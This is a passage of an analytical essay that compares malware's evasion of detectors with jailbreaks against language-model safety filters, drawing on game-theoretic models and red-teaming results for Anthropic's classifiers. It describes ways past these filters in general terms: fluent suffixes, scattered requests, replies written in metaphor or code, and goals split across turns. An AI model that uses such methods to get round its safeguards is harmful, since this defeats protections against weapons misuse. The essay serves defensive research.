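Over time, more malware checked for debuggers, which analysts use to step through a program, and for the delays that monitoring causes. Less malware checked for virtual machines or for the small disks and memories typical of sandboxes. A method of recognizing a virtual machine from its network hardware was the most common trick in 2016 and 2017 but had dropped out of the top 20 by 2020.

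Maffia and colleagues suggest that attackers abandoned checks for virtual machines because many companies had moved their servers onto them, so malware that refused to run on a virtual machine would miss valuable victims. If so, attackers gave up a method of evasion that still worked. Checks for debuggers may have become more common because there were more skilled analysts. The study did not test either explanation.

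Detectors can use these checks to identify malware, but harmless programs make similar checks for other reasons. The four most common tricks had so many legitimate uses that Maffia and colleagues left them out of their results. They also kept only malicious files that at least ten antivirus products had flagged, so the yearly figures could leave out the malware that was best at evading detection.

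### When disguise stopped being enough

Non-executable memory protects a computer regardless of how code looks. The operating system marks areas of memory that hold data, and the processor won't run any code an attacker injects there, whether it consists of strange bytes, normal-looking traffic or perfect English. Windows calls this Data Execution Prevention.

Attackers can still exploit a memory error to change which existing instructions a program runs next. In a return-to-libc attack, they redirect the program to a useful standard library function already in memory. Return-oriented programming links many short fragments of existing code. Mason and colleagues cite work from 2008 on this technique as evidence that attackers could get around non-executable memory. Because these attacks inject no code, a detector that looks for injected code will miss them.

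Attackers have to know where code is to reuse it. Address randomization places programs and libraries at unpredictable locations in memory, so an attacker has to guess the location or find another flaw that reveals it. A wrong guess often crashes the program. Mason and colleagues cite published ways around randomization too, and conclude that no combination of protections seemed to eliminate code injection.

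In the terms used for jailbreaks, running injected code was essential to the method but not to the harm. Non-executable memory stopped injected code from running, so attackers could not get around it by changing how the code looked. Reusing existing code takes more work than injecting new code, and attackers had much less reason to develop ways of doing it while injected code still ran. Code reuse is a clearer case of innovation than blending, which the field study did not find in use.

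Attackers could also choose easier targets. Polychronakis and colleagues thought that the spread of firewalls and operating-system protections had led attackers to target less protected programs, such as mail and backup servers. The second most attacked service in their data belonged to a corporate virus scanner. They had no earlier data for comparison, so this shift is plausible but not proven.

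### Attackers who use legitimate tools

Attackers can reuse whole programs as well as fragments of code. In an attack that "lives off the land", an intruder uses legitimate tools already on the computer. Security software often permits tools such as PowerShell, which Windows administrators use to run commands. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) notes that using such tools leaves no malware signatures. These attacks are also hard for anomaly detectors to catch, according to *OAMAC* (2026), because administrators use the same functions for legitimate work.

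These attacks resemble semantic jailbreaks more than blending attacks do. A blending attack hides foreign code among normal-looking bytes, but a PowerShell command may be completely ordinary and harmful only because of who runs it and why.

Such tools are common in serious attacks. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) extracted 2,582 mentions of attack techniques from 175 reports on sophisticated, long-running hacking campaigns. Command and scripting tools were among the most frequent, with 77 mentions, though that category also includes scripts attackers write themselves. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) cites a US government advisory on the Play ransomware group, updated in June 2025. The advisory lists PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running programs on other computers, among the main tools the group uses to spread through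 a network.

The security company CrowdStrike says in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) that 82% of the intrusions it detected in 2025 involved no malware. The figure covers more than the use of system tools, because CrowdStrike also describes intruders who log in with valid passwords or move through trusted online services.

Evading detectors is one reason to work this way. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) says that attackers want to blend in and avoid leaving files that would trigger security products. But using an installed tool also saves an attacker from writing malware, and a stolen password may make breaking in unnecessary. Both would be attractive even without detectors, and none of these sources compares attackers who face detectors with attackers who don't.

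Even a legitimate tool like PsExec leaves recognizable traces on disk and in memory, but defenders have to combine several kinds of records to see them. They also have to judge whether the activity makes sense, because the tool's presence doesn't prove an attack. *Living off the Local Model* explores how attackers could use language models built into web browsers in the same way, including models that the computer's owner may not know about.

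### Where the parallel with language models breaks down

Encryption changes how attack code looks but not what it does. After the decoder has run, the computer follows the original instructions, so a blending attack is no more powerful than the original on a computer with no detector. Rewording a jailbreak, however, changes the attack itself and may make it work better or worse. The history of disguised code therefore provides almost no evidence about whether pressure to write fluently makes jailbreaks stronger on an undefended model.

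Disguise also took malware authors more effort than it takes jailbreakers. Making machine code resemble normal traffic or English required special engineering, and crude code usually worked well enough. Jailbreakers can easily write prose, whereas gibberish attacks require engineering. Malware authors' reluctance to disguise their code better is therefore a poor guide to what jailbreakers will do.

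A chatbot also receives a much wider range of normal input, including poems, computer code and questions in many languages. PAYL could learn a narrow profile for one service at one site, and attackers still managed to match it. A profile of normal chatbot messages has to be much looser, which gives attackers more ways to match it.

Language models also have no built-in equivalent of non-executable memory. A processor can block data from running as code because the operating system has marked where the data is, but a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Developers can try to build a separation around the model so that text from a web page cannot direct an agent. This separation would not stop a jailbreak, because the user is supposed to give the chatbot instructions.

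## When does a filter make attackers stronger, and when does it only raise their costs?

Non-executable memory gave attackers a reason to learn how to reuse existing code, but code reuse would have worked before that defense existed. The defense only took away an option, so it is puzzling how blocking an attack could ever make attackers stronger.

### Why a filter can't create new attacks

Let $S$ be the set of all inputs that would succeed against a model with no filter, and let $P$ be the set of inputs that a filter lets through. With the filter in place, only inputs in both sets succeed. If $u(a)$ is the attacker's profit from attack $a$, then

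$$\max_{a \in S \cap P} u(a) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in S} u(a).$$

An attacker who always knew the best possible attack could therefore never gain from a filter.

The argument applies to filters that either block an input or pass it on unchanged. A defense that alters the input can make new attacks work. For example, when Jain and colleagues split words into fragments, Vicuna complied with plain harmful requests more often.

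A bigger limitation is that $S$ includes attacks nobody has discovered. Real attackers choose from the few methods they know. Developing another takes time and money, so they may not bother while an old method still works. A filter that blocks the old method can give them a reason to develop a new one. They can then use the new method against other services, including ones with no filter, and other attackers can copy it.

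### How long attackers keep old methods

Research on software exploits suggests that attackers put off developing new exploits. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied criminals who attack large numbers of computers through known flaws. The paper cites earlier findings that such attacks used only about 100 of 50,000 reported flaws. Most of these criminals take exploits from a shared pool, often by buying or renting them.

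In their model, an exploit that initially works on a fraction $\theta$ of $N$ computers still works on

$$N\theta e^{-\lambda t}$$

of them after time $t$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which owners fix the flaw. A new exploit has a large fixed cost, so attackers wait until the old one has lost much of its value. Allodi and colleagues report that two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec support the model's predictions.

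*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of this work, found that an exploit lasted two years before another replaced it. The rate of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on time or on knowledge of the flaw. This fits the idea that attackers develop new methods when defenders take away the old ones. But a software update removes the flaw itself, which an artifact filter doesn't do, and the replacement exploits weren't necessarily more powerful.

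### A game with costs on both sides

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which both players have costs. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a legitimate email. The owner may also have to pay to measure some features of a message. The spammer gains from each delivered message, but changing the message's features reduces that gain, for example because a reworded advertisement sells less.

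If changing feature $i$ of a message from $x_i$ to $x'_i$ costs $W_i(x_i, x'_i)$, the spammer solves

$$\min_{x'} \sum_i W_i(x_i, x'_i) \quad \text{subject to the filter accepting } x'.$$

The spammer disguises a message only if doing so costs less than a delivered message is worth. Suppose a delivered message is worth 20, each added word costs 1, and the best available words each lower the spam score by 0.5. Disguising a message 8 points over the threshold takes 16 words, which is worthwhile, but a message 12 points over would take 24, so the spammer gives up.

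A filter owner who knows the spammer's costs can work out which messages the spammer would disguise, and how. If $A(x)$ is the disguised version of spam message $x$, the chance of seeing a particular message $x'$ as spam becomes

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

A message with suspicious words and just enough innocent ones to pass now looks like disguised spam.

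Dalvi and colleagues tested this on email from a linguistics mailing list, containing 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate email counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary naive Bayes filter | Filter that anticipates the method |
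|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the filter anticipated the disguise, it also blocked fewer legitimate emails, one or none instead of two. Spammers would rarely send an undisguised message, so a message that looked a little like spam was more likely to be legitimate.

These results are the best case for the defender, who knew exactly what the spammer could do and what each change cost. Replacing words with synonyms was the least effective disguise against the ordinary filter but the most effective against the filter built to account for the spammer's method.

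Dalvi and colleagues let spammers repeatedly add words and the filter repeatedly retrain in response. Spammers used certain innocent words so often that the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammers then dropped those words, a later filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammers went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, so neither side kept getting stronger.

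The spammers in this game could not have innovated, because they knew every possible change and its cost from the start. The game shows how a filter raises an attacker's costs, but it leaves out the cost of developing new attacks, so it can't show whether a filter would make developing them worthwhile.

### Choosing a filter with the response in mind

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, used a game in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. The defender, who is the leader, chooses a filter with settings $w$. The email senders, who are the follower, then change their messages to suit their own interests. If $D_w$ is the set of their best responses to $w$ and $L(w, d)$ is the defender's loss when they respond with $d$, the defender chooses

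$$w^* = \arg\min_w \max_{d \in D_w} L(w, d).$$

The defender therefore judges each filter by how well it will work after the senders have responded to it, not on existing spam. A spammer wants to make money, which only partly conflicts with what an email provider wants, so Brückner and Scheffer didn't assume that the senders wanted to harm the defender as much as possible.

The filters were trained on 400 old messages at a time and tested on later email from four collections, three of which covered several years. The best leader-follower filter was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and worse in five. Compared with a filter based on a game in which both sides move at once, it was better in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. Anticipating the attacker's response helped a great deal, but the order of moves made little difference.

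The advantage was small on a collection that covered about three months, and it shrank as the filters received more training data. Testing filters on real email sent later is more demanding than testing them against a simulated spammer. But spam changes for reasons unrelated to filters, so the results don't prove that the senders were responding to filters.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies the same idea to jailbreaks. It calls a prompt fragile if it fails but is close to many successful jailbreaks, since an attacker would need only a small change to succeed.

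### An example with development costs

An invented example shows how a filter can lead to more successful attacks. Suppose each success is worth $20 to an attacker who can target two sites, A and B. A crude attack costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time at both. A fluent attack costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time at A and 60% at B, but someone must first spend $5,000 to develop it. Zhu and colleagues' readable suffixes similarly succeeded more often than gibberish ones on GPT-3.5 with no perplexity filter in place.

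Site A then installs a filter that stops 95% of crude attacks and no fluent ones. Crude attacks there now succeed $0.40 \times 0.05 = 2\%$ of the time. The table shows the average profit per attempt, which is $20 times the success rate, minus the cost of the attempt.

| Attack | Site A, no filter | Site A, with filter | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | $7 | –$0.60 | $7 |
| Fluent, once developed | $5 | $5 | $9 |

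In the first case, an attacker makes 2,000 attempts at each site. With no filter, crude attacks at both sites earn $2{,}000 \times (7 + 7) = \$28{,}000$. The fluent attack would be best used only at B, for total earnings of $2{,}000 \times (7 + 9) - 5{,}000 = \$27{,}000$. Developing it isn't worth the money, so the attacker stays with the crude attack and succeeds 1,600 times.

With the filter, crude attacks lose money at A. Using them only at B earns $2{,}000 \times 7 = \$14{,}000$, while developing the fluent attack and using it at both sites earns $2{,}000 \times (5 + 9) - 5{,}000 = \$23{,}000$. So the attacker develops the fluent attack and succeeds 800 times at A and 1,200 times at B, for a total of 2,000.

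The filter has reduced this attacker's profit by $5,000, which is consistent with the argument about $S$ and $P$, but successful attacks have risen by 400. All of the increase is at site B, which didn't install a filter. Site A paid for a filter and still has 800 successful attacks.

An attacker who makes 500 attempts at each site responds differently. Before the filter, crude attacks earn \$7,000 and succeed 400 times. Afterward, crude attacks on B alone earn $500 \times 7 = \$3{,}500$, while developing the fluent attack earns $500 \times (5 + 9) - 5{,}000 = \$2{,}000$. The attacker therefore abandons A, and successes fall from 400 to 200.

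Without a filter, developing the fluent attack is worthwhile only for attackers who make more than 2,500 attempts per site. The filter lowers that threshold to about 714. Attackers below the new threshold become less successful, and those above 2,500 would have used the fluent attack anyway. The filter adds successes only for attackers between the two thresholds, who switch to the fluent attack because of it. If all attackers were like the two in the example, the filter would increase total successes only with more than one large attacker for every two small ones.

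The result also depends on the fluent attack's higher success rate at B. If it succeeded only 40% of the time there, the large attacker would still develop it and use it at A, but would continue with crude attacks at B. The attacker would then have 1,600 successes, as many as before the filter, and the filter would only have raised its costs.

A site that anticipates the attacker's response might choose a weaker filter. If A's filter stopped only 30% of crude attacks, the large attacker would earn $23,200 by continuing with them and $23,000 by developing the fluent attack. It would therefore keep the crude attack and succeed 560 times at A, compared with 800 times against the 95% filter. The weaker filter would be worse against small attackers, because the stronger one makes them leave A.

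If B installed the 95% filter too, small attackers could no longer profit from the crude attack on either site. Developing the fluent attack would earn them $2,000, so they would do it. Each would then succeed 500 times, more than before either site had a filter.

### What happens when someone publishes the method

Once somebody publishes the fluent attack, other attackers can use it without paying the $5,000. The small attacker then earns $500 \times (5 + 9) = \$7{,}000$ and succeeds 500 times. Together, one large attacker and ten small ones succeed 5,600 times before the filter, 4,000 times after it, and 7,000 times once the attack is public.

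The last figure would also be 7,000 if A had no filter and the method became public, because everyone would then use the fluent attack at B. The filter caused the increase only if nobody would have developed and published the method without the filter.

Academic researchers often do the work of developing jailbreaks and publish the results. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) uses fictional characters to describe how this can happen with fake videos. A researcher publishes a way to defeat detectors, and a student adds the code to a free video editor, neither of them intending any harm. A school bully who could never have written the code then uses the editor to embarrass classmates.

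Cheaper development would reduce the filter's influence. The blog post *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, describes a 2025 paper that calculates an exploit's value similarly, as the profit from all its victims minus the cost of developing it. If language models cut the development cost in the example to $500, both attackers would use the fluent attack even without a filter. Installing a filter at A would then raise their costs without changing the number of successes.

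### Scammers who choose to look suspicious

Some attackers have a reason to keep an obvious artifact. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for help or an advance payment. In one online collection, 51% of such emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although many people already associated these stories with fraud.

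Sending a scam email takes almost no effort, but persuading someone who replies to send money can take many hours, which are wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying. Herley argues that an absurd story keeps most people who would become suspicious from replying, and leaves the most gullible.

Suppose an absurd email gets 100 replies and 10 people pay $1,000 each, while a believable one gets 2,000 replies and 15 people pay $1,000 each. If each conversation costs $20 in labor, the absurd email earns $10{,}000 - 2{,}000 = \$8{,}000$ and the believable one loses $40{,}000 - 15{,}000 = \$25{,}000$. A filter that blocked absurd emails would hurt scammers even if every believable one got through.

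Herley shows mathematically how sensitive such scams are to wasted effort. In one example, a victim is worth nine times the cost of a failed attempt. When the share of people who would pay falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the number of victims an attacker can profitably pursue falls by a factor of almost 24. Herley therefore suggests that defenders could add fake victims to waste scammers' time.

Herley did not test different emails, so the explanation remains a plausible argument. Scammers might also mention Nigeria because they copy old templates, just as some spammers kept using outdated software.

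Language models give scammers less reason to tell absurd stories, because the models can take over the conversations with people who reply. The essay *LLMs and Phishing* argues that the labor of these conversations, not the number of replies, limits scams run by people. If a chatbot reduced the cost of each conversation to $0.50, the absurd email would earn $9,950 and the believable one $14,000. Scammers would then prefer the believable email whether or not a filter blocked the absurd one.

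WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment that compared chatbots with people in simulated romance scams, which lead up to a fake investment. The results suggest that chatbots could handle most of the long trust-building conversation, and do it more effectively than people.

Scammers can also use models, instead of an absurd story, to select victims. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found that an automated tool profiled its targets accurately 88% of the time. Its personalized emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group. The study had only 101 participants in four groups, so it can't rule out a moderate difference between the tool and the experts.

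### Using a detector that won't last

A detector that attackers will eventually evade can still be useful in the meantime. Suppose the large attacker in the example spreads 2,000 attempts per site over a year and can attack only B while developing the fluent method. If development takes four months, the attacker has 1,600 successes that year, the same as with no filter. If it takes longer, the filter reduces the total.

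How far ahead the attacker plans also matters. Someone planning two years ahead would make 4,000 attempts per site, enough to justify developing the fluent attack even without a filter. The filter would then reduce successes only until the fluent attack was ready.

Defenders sometimes consider keeping such a detector secret or saving it for emergencies. Leibowicz and colleagues, who examined this choice for detectors that look for artifacts in fake images, audio and video, argue that each use makes a detector less likely to work in the future, especially against skilled opponents. If anyone can submit unlimited files to a detector that catches 99.9% of fakes, an attacker needs about 1,000 altered versions on average to get one through.

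The argument against keeping a detector secret is that it then protects few people. Journalists and fact-checkers can't use it, and outside researchers can't improve it. Newsrooms in poorer countries are especially likely to lack access. A government's hackers may steal it anyway. Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a compromise, in which a small trusted group uses the best detectors on the most serious cases and a wider group has limited access to weaker ones.

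Keeping a poor detector secret also doesn't make it accurate. In a 2020 competition to detect fake videos, the most accurate entry on real users' videos was right only about 65% of the time, even though nobody had designed those videos to evade it. The same entry was right about 82% of the time on videos that Facebook had made for the contest.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a formula for a similar decision, in which a government must choose when to use a secret way into an enemy's computers. The formula also suits a detector. Let $S$ now be the chance that the detector will still work next year if the defender uses it this year, and $P$ the chance if the defender doesn't. If the defender uses it only when the stakes $s$ reach a threshold $T$, its value is

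$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \geq T)\,G(T)}{(1 - wP) + \Pr(s \geq T)\,w(P - S)},$$

where $G(T)$ is the average benefit when the defender does use it, and $w$ is how much a benefit next year is worth compared with one now.

Suppose each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with $w = 0.9$, $P = 0.8$ and $S = 0.1$. Using the detector every year gives a value of 3.85, and waiting for stakes of at least 3 gives 4.29, which is 11% more. If the possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, waiting for at least 16 is best and gives 41% more than using the detector every year.

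Holding a detector back is therefore most useful when a few attacks matter far more than the rest, and when the detector would keep working if unused but soon stop working once used. A newsroom checking a video that could start a war may be in that position. When the stakes are always about the same, as with ordinary spam, the best choice in Axelrod and Iliev's model is to use the detector immediately and for as long as it works.

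The formula leaves out any stronger attack that using the detector might provoke. But it may also make defenders too cautious if they underestimate $S$, because attackers can be slow to adapt. The SpamAssassin rule that Justin Mason tracked was still catching spam a year after it became public.

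## Do defenses that judge meaning and output avoid the problem?

A jailbreaker can write a prompt without gibberish but still needs the model to produce forbidden content. A filter that reads the model's reply and blocks such content therefore checks for something the attacker can't give up, however fluent the prompt is.

Attackers can respond by having the model disguise its reply. This tends to hurt them more than disguising a prompt does, because a model makes more mistakes when it answers in riddles or code, and an amateur can't tell which parts are wrong.

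But attackers need the information, not any particular wording of it. Plain wording is therefore also an artifact, although an expensive one to drop.

### An output filter that ignored the style of the prompt

*Logit-Gap Steering* compared the two kinds of filter directly. It tested three kinds of suffix on 13 open models: natural-looking text, gibberish from Zou and colleagues' search, and random characters. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of eight suffixes of the same kind worked. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

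| Suffixes | No filter | Perplexity filter on the prompt | Llama Guard 3 on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-looking | 76.9 | 76.0 | 17.5 |
| Gibberish from a search | 64.7 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Random characters | 54.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 |

The perplexity filter stopped almost all the gibberish from the search and almost nothing else. Random characters got through because their perplexity was about 870, below the filter's threshold of 1,000. Llama Guard 3, which labels text as safe or harmful, blocked all three kinds at similar rates, between 52% and 56%. An attacker facing only this output filter would gain little by making a suffix more fluent.

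The natural-looking suffixes still succeeded most often behind Llama Guard. *Logit-Gap Steering* attributes this to the variety among its eight suffixes: when one failed on a request, another often worked. The experiment shows that the prompt's style did not affect the filter, but because none of the attacks tried to disguise the reply, it does not show that the filter would be hard to evade.

### Classifiers trained on a written policy

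Anthropic built a more elaborate defense of this kind to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The defense, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a written policy, or constitution, that lists forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, a classifier would refuse too many harmless questions.

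A language model without safety training then wrote requests and replies for each category. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. They also had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques.

They altered harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which makes the classifier less likely to rely on style. If role-play appears in 30% of the harmful examples and 1% of the harmless ones, it adds $\log 30 \approx 3.4$ to the score in a naive Bayes filter, and a classifier can do well by flagging role-play. If it appears in 30% of both, it adds nothing, and the classifier has to use something else, such as the subject of the request.

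The finished system has two classifiers. One reads the prompt. The other reads the reply as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the chance that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply.

The input classifier also blocks prompts that try to set up a code for the reply, because the output classifier might miss harmful content written in that code. Harmless puzzles can use codes too, so here the defense does rely on an artifact.

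### What the first red teamers found

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means attacking it on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. About 183 took part actively, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most requests in a subject. The red teamers had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and a language model compared the answers they got with those of an unprotected model.

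None of the 113 reports in Sharma and colleagues' study answered all ten questions with at least half of the unprotected model's detail, though nine answered more than six. When they required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no report answered more than five.

The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that blocks chemical weapons requests. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unprotected model, used 23.7% more computation, and cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. But those jailbreaks came from a prepared collection, which included some aimed at systems with classifiers. The thousands of hours of red teaming tested the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

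The red teamers adapted to the prototype. In the best reports, they mostly reworded questions to sound harmless or got the model to write very long answers that scored points for their length. None of the successful attacks used many-shot prompting or other well-known methods that leave the harmful request in plain view. Sharma and colleagues think that the red teamers had mostly exploited the grading, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than an unprotected model's.

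They also ran a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts on other versions of the system. Even on a model with no safety training and no classifiers, only about 16% of the prompts produced a harmful answer. The rate was 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

The starting point was probably low because red teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Most of their prompts got nothing harmful out of an undefended model, so these attackers had not become more dangerous to such a model. But a random sample presumably includes many early and failed attempts, so the 16% probably understates how well the best prompts worked.

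### Disguised replies and the 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two better ways around the classifiers, which Anthropic found in later tests. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless-looking material and has the model put them together. In the other, the model replies in metaphors or substitute words. This works because the output classifier didn't see the prompt, and without it the reply seems innocent.

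Disguises did damage the answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split the request and disguised the reply, using a difficult multiple-choice science test on which guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. As a share of the model's advantage over guessing, the attacks kept

$$\frac{32.3 - 25}{74.2 - 25} \approx 15\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{49 - 25}{74.2 - 25} \approx 49\%.$$

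The first attack left the model performing little better than guessing, but the second preserved about half of its advantage over guessing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this variation that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

Their main remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It made the defense 50% more expensive, so they then looked for savings. The cheapest part of the final system is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the protected model computes internally as it processes text. If $\psi_t$ stands for those numbers at token $t$, the probe estimates the chance of harm as

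$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from training and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute $\psi_t$ anyway. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

The probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those conversations, the final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The table compares four systems that red teamers attacked. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

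| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the newer systems. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed.

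Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They also failed to find one that got the third system to answer all the questions, but experts outside the bounty program found one using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty program that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The improvement in refusals is more certain. The final system refused 1 in 2,000 real queries, and some of those refusals may have been correct, while Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters flagged about 1 in 10 ordinary instructions. The difference is partly because Anthropic's system covers only a few subjects that most people never ask about.

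### How much work a general jailbreak takes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they needed 10 minutes for the first system, because an attack that was already public worked on it, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

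The second system's defenses thus led at least professional testers to innovate. They also made a successful attack take about 40 times as much expert time. That time matters less to an attacker who can reuse the result, because a universal jailbreak works on many requests, like the fluent attack that cost $5,000 to develop in the earlier example. However, once somebody reports a jailbreak, a company can fix it in a model that it runs itself.

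AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and says the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This weakens the argument that evading these defenses ruins the answers, since skilled attackers can evidently avoid most of the loss of accuracy.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, Davies reports that for one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, but one for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. An attacker hardly needs to adapt if their goal is outside the protected subjects, and can otherwise switch to a model from a less careful company.

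Davies attributes the gains more to companies' targeted investment in defenses, such as separate classifiers, than to models becoming smarter. In AISI's data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies also says the testers developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and expects dedicated attackers to keep doing this. Better content filters can therefore make each new attack take more effort, but they still select for skilled attackers.

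### Training on fixed attacks and on fresh ones

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse attacks. With a fixed collection of attacks $a_1, \dots, a_m$, training looks for model settings $\theta$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, a_i),$$

where $\ell$ is large if the model complies. Any feature that the attacks share will help to lower this number, whether or not the harm depends on it. The retrained detector in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which flagged harmless pop-ups along with malicious ones, had apparently found such a shortcut.

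Training inside an attack loop instead aims for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_{a \in A} \ell(\theta, a(r))\right].$$

For each harmful request $r$, an automated attacker searches a set $A$ of attacks for the one that works best on the current model. The developers train the model on the attacks it finds, and the attacker searches again. If the model starts to rely on an artifact that the attacker can drop, the next round of attacks won't have it, so relying on it stops working.

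The loop can remove only the shortcuts that its attacker can avoid. If $A$ contains only gibberish suffixes, each round brings new gibberish, and the model can do well by learning to refuse gibberish. The developers will then have trained a perplexity filter into the model. Role-play prompts would still work, and attackers would have the same reason to switch to them as they would with a separate filter.

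Adversarial training is more likely to teach a model to recognize harm if the attacker can write in many styles. The training data also needs harmless requests in those same styles, so that training penalizes the model for refusing a request because of its style. Developers can check what a model has learned by attaching the attack suffixes to harmless requests. If the model refuses those too, it has learned to recognize the style rather than the harm.

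In a small experiment, *Logit-Gap Steering* trained two models to resist a fixed set of four natural-looking suffixes, then tested them against four others made by a different method and against a search for new ones. On the model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the four other suffixes still succeeded 63.8% of the time and the new search 56.2%. On the model with seven billion, the rates were 1.5% and zero, while refusals of harmless requests rose only to 1.7%.

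The smaller model learned little beyond the attacks it trained on, but the larger one generalized well, so training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't always fail. However, this result comes from one training set-up, and every attack was a suffix. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which were not limited to suffixes, succeeded on every request against a model trained to resist jailbreaks.

Anthropic's classifiers fall between the two approaches. Their training data included newly written attacks, but these were based on descriptions of known techniques. Overall, the work resembles a slow loop run by people, in which red teamers broke one version, Anthropic redesigned it, and more red teamers attacked the new version. People can vary their attacks in almost any way, which makes $A$ very large, but each round takes months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using automated attacks to improve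 the training data.

### Harmless parts, dual-use questions and new formats

Even a filter that recognized harmful meaning perfectly would let through requests that are harmless on their own, and attackers can combine these into a harmful project. Some of the red teamers in 2025 tried this, and Pratap and colleagues found in their audit that spreading a goal over four turns worked in 42% of conversations. Checking the whole conversation helps, unless the attacker spreads the parts across several conversations or accounts.

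Splitting a task takes knowledge, because the attacker has to know what the parts are and how they fit together. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a project with $N$ steps to show how the classifiers might hinder a beginner. Their best red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step independently has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting one for every step is

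$$0.6^N,$$

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. An expert who already knows seven of the steps needs only three answers, and gets them all 22% of the time. The steps in a real project aren't independent, and attackers can retry or make do with partial answers, so only the direction of the difference is reliable. These defenses favor attackers who already know a lot. That is some comfort, since Anthropic's main worry is that a chatbot could let beginners do what only experts can do now.

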